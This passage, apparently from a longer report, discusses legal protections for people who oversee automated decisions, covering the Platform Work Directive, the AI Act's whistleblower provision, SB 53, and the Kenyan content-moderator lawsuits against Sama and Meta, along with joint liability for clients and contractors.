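A widely shared claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate is weaker evidence. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the patients' complaint, where the figure covers only appealed denials. By the complaint's estimate, about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and they probably had stronger cases than the rest.

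The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Even if they win, coordinators who lost their jobs will get nothing, because the claims concern the patients' insurance. CMS says Medicare insurers may not end this care on the basis of a prediction alone, and they stay responsible for work they delegate, but neither rule protects an employee who resists a forecast.

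### Job protection in the Platform Work Directive

EU law explicitly protects a small group of overseers from retaliation. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing companies that use automated systems to manage people's work. A platform must have enough people to oversee the decisions that those systems make or support. It must give them the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override decisions. The directive protects these overseers from "dismissal or its equivalent", discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions.

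Suppose a delivery platform's software recommends suspending a courier for late deliveries. An overseer finds that a bridge closure caused the delays and rejects the recommendation. The platform may not punish the overseer for that, and a bonus that shrank with every rejection would be hard to defend. The platform could still dismiss an overseer who never opened the files, because the protection covers overseers only for doing their job.

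Article 10 probably protects contractors' staff, because it covers "the persons charged by the digital labour platform" with oversight and does not require them to be the platform's employees. A platform could object that the contractor chose the individuals. In a comparable case, the GDPR forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise data protection officers for doing their job, and it lets an outside firm fill the role. EU data protection regulators have said this protection should cover both the firm's contract and the individuals who do the work.

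A platform can retaliate against overseers through its contract with the firm that employs them, without dismissing anyone. If the platform declines to renew the contract after too many overrides, the firm may make the overseers redundant for lack of work. National laws and courts determine whether that counts as the "equivalent" of dismissal.

In most of the EU, those laws do not exist yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that had done so, and said that about half of the others were debating legislation. The fourth appears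 to be Lithuania, judging by the countries listed with a Hungarian news report, Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. A person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an overseer at a private platform in one of the other 23 countries has to rely on ordinary employment law.

The bank isn't a digital labour platform, so Article 10 doesn't cover its reviewers, wherever they work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Parliament wanted people to oversee the systems that manage workers and to make the decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. Only the Commission can formally propose such a law, and that month it had begun consulting unions and employers on a possible Quality Jobs Act, including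 on algorithmic management. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* also mentions guidance on algorithmic management, but guidance would not give a dismissed overseer a legal claim.

A law on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or assess workers, might not protect the bank's reviewers even if it applied to every workplace. It would cover a program that rated the reviewers' speed, but the credit-scoring system assesses customers. To protect a reviewer who overrides a credit score, lawmakers would have to extend the job protection in Article 10 to overseers of every high-risk AI system, most simply by adding it to Article 26 of the AI Act.

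### Reporting a breach of the law

Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive bans retaliation against people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. If someone reports a breach and then loses their job, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. A confidentiality agreement cannot take these rights away.

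The directive expressly protects people who work under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. But it requires the bank to open its internal reporting channel to its own workers, and lets it choose whether to admit others. A contractor's reviewer without access to that channel could report to the contractor, which may be the source of the problem, or go directly to the authorities. The bank should open its channel to contractors' reviewers so that it can learn about problems such as a careless night shift before the regulator does.

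Article 87 will be of limited use to these reviewers until December 2027, when the bank's duty to assign competent overseers takes effect and they can report breaches of it. They can already report breaches of data protection law under the same directive. Reviewers outside the EU would have more trouble, since they might have to ask a local court to enforce the retaliation ban against a local employer.

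California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers. The protection applies when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. An early draft included contractors, but the final text covers only employees. The state's later law on AI auditors, AB 1405, protects auditors' own staff.

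| Law | What the person may do safely | Does it cover contractors' staff? | Does it cover the bank's reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Oversee and override decisions about platform workers | Probably | No |
| AI Act, Article 87 | Report a breach of the Act | Yes | Yes, once the bank's duties apply |
| California's SB 53 | Report catastrophic risks and breaches at a frontier developer | No | No |

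Whistleblowing laws are a poor substitute for rules that protect overseers who override an AI system. A reviewer who corrects 15 misread payslips in a week has not reported a breach of the law, so a manager who cuts that reviewer's bonus in response may not have broken whistleblowing laws. Lynch's requests for a few more days of rehabilitation were also ordinary disagreements, of the kind an overseer has to be able to voice every day.

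### What content moderators see

The work itself is dangerous for some overseers. Social networks use automated filters to find posts that break their rules. The filters remove some posts and send others to human moderators, who compare them with the rules and decide whether they stay. Moderators also handle complaints from users. Rani and Williams (2026) explain in *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* that algorithms can flag keywords but struggle with satire, cultural nuance and intent. People therefore have to look at material that may include killings, self-harm and child abuse.

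The International Labour Organization (the UN's labour agency, where Rani and Williams work) surveyed workers at outsourcing firms in India and Kenya in 2022 and 2023. The Kenyan workers earned $1.10 an hour, and many in both countries had no paid sick leave. Some content moderators had to complete a task every 50 seconds. At that speed, an eight-hour shift without breaks would mean 576 items. If one in 20 were graphic, a moderator would see about 29 of them a day and more than 6,000 in a working year.

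Employers have also limited where moderators can seek help. According to Rani and Williams, threats in non-disclosure agreements can keep moderators from independent healthcare and leave them with doctors the company has approved. A moderator may not trust one of these doctors with a diagnosis that could end their employment or support a claim against the company.

### The Kenyan cases

The outsourcing firm Sama moderated Facebook posts for Meta from an office in Nairobi. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, lost his job there in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues. In 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging exploitation, union-busting and inadequate psychological support. *Time* magazine had reported that some moderators there took home as little as $1.50 an hour.

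Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. A group of moderators, which grew to about 185, sued all three companies. They alleged that Sama had unlawfully made them redundant and that Majorel had refused to hire former Sama staff.

In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on medical evidence filed in the group's case. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the moderators. He diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), along with anxiety and depression. The PTSD was severe or extremely severe in 81 percent of them, most of whom had left the job at least a year earlier.

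The 144 had volunteered for assessments that supported their own lawsuit, so they may have been in worse health than their colleagues. But even if none of the other 41 claimants had PTSD, 78 percent of the whole group would. It is harder to say how much of the illness came from the work, because nobody had assessed the moderators in the same way before they started, and there was no comparison group of similar people in other jobs. Losing their income, and in some cases facing the loss of the right to live in Kenya, could also have made them worse.

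Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators. A labour court rejected this argument in Motaung's case in February 2023. That June, in an interim ruling in the group's case, a judge treated Meta as the moderators' principal employer and Sama as its agent, because Meta supplied the work and the digital workspace and set the standards. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and allowed both cases to continue in Kenya. It did not decide whether Meta had harmed the moderators.

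### Which safeguards work

In an earlier case, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators, most of whom had worked for contractors. It also agreed to require its US contractors to provide regular sessions with licensed counsellors, and to change the review software so that videos would play without sound and in black and white by default. Meta told the *Guardian* in 2024 that its contracts with outside firms required counselling, training and round-the-clock support, and that moderators could blur or mute the content they reviewed.

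The evidence for these changes mostly concerns how people feel at work. Two Google researchers, Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan, tested altered images with working reviewers in 2019. Removing the colour significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to work with. Blurring can also make reviews less accurate, because a reviewer who can't make out an image can't check the filter's decision. The experiment measured mood, so it does not show whether fewer reviewers would develop PTSD.

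Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators and found more distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. The link was weaker for moderators who had supportive colleagues and feedback on why their work mattered. Healthier people may find it easier to get on with colleagues, so the survey can't prove that support prevents illness. But it suggests that counselling alone is the wrong remedy if the queue of material they review stays the same.

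Rani and Williams therefore want legal limits on exposure and a ban on inhumane quotas. They also call for independent mental health care at any hour, continuing for at least two years after a moderator leaves, because PTSD can appear late. Kanyanya's findings support extending care this way, since most of the people he diagnosed had left the job long before. The case for limiting exposure is the strongest because it reduces the cause of the harm, but it costs more than a black-and-white setting because the contractor needs more moderators for the same queue.

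### What joint liability would change

An employer normally owes its staff a safe workplace and fair treatment, so these duties fall first on the contractor. But the client often controls the pace of the work, the number of disturbing posts and the software, so a contractor whose staff use Meta's software can't, for example, turn off the sound in it.

EU law already divides such duties for temporary agency workers. Under a 1991 directive, the company where they work is responsible for health and safety conditions during the assignment, alongside any duties national law gives the agency. The bank would have this duty if an agency sent reviewers to work in its offices under its managers. It probably would not if the same people worked in a contractor's building under the contractor's managers, even if the bank set their pace.

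Joint liability would let an injured worker claim the full amount from either the contractor or its client, as Article 82 of the GDPR does for people harmed by a data protection breach. Suppose a contractor employs 500 moderators, and 50 of them fall ill each year at a cost of €40,000 each, or €2 million in total. Better protection would cost €600,000 a year and halve the illnesses, saving €1 million. The contractor has only €500,000 and no insurance. It would lose that money whether or not it protected the moderators, so it has no financial reason to do so. If a wealthy client were also liable, the two companies together would save €400,000 a year by protecting the moderators.

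The client might respond to joint liability by moving the work to a country without it, or by replacing moderators with AI. The client would also have to spend more on supervising its contractors. A contractor might become careless if it expected the client to pay for any harm, so the client should be able to recover money from a contractor that caused the harm. Moving the work abroad is the hardest response for one country to prevent, and the Kenyan moderators saw how easily Meta could change contractors.

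The Platform Work Directive requires member states to give workers whom a platform engages through an intermediary the same protection as those it engages directly, through joint liability where appropriate. This provision does not mention the platform's overseers.

Joint liability would help with retaliation too. If a reviewer overrides many scores, the bank could ask the contractor to move that person to another client. The contractor would probably agree, and the reviewer could not easily sue the bank. Until the law changes, the bank can promise in the contract not to request a reviewer's removal because of their overrides, and the contractor can promise not to penalise reviewers for overriding scores. The contract should let reviewers enforce both promises themselves, because a contractor that wants its contract renewed is unlikely to sue the bank on their behalf.
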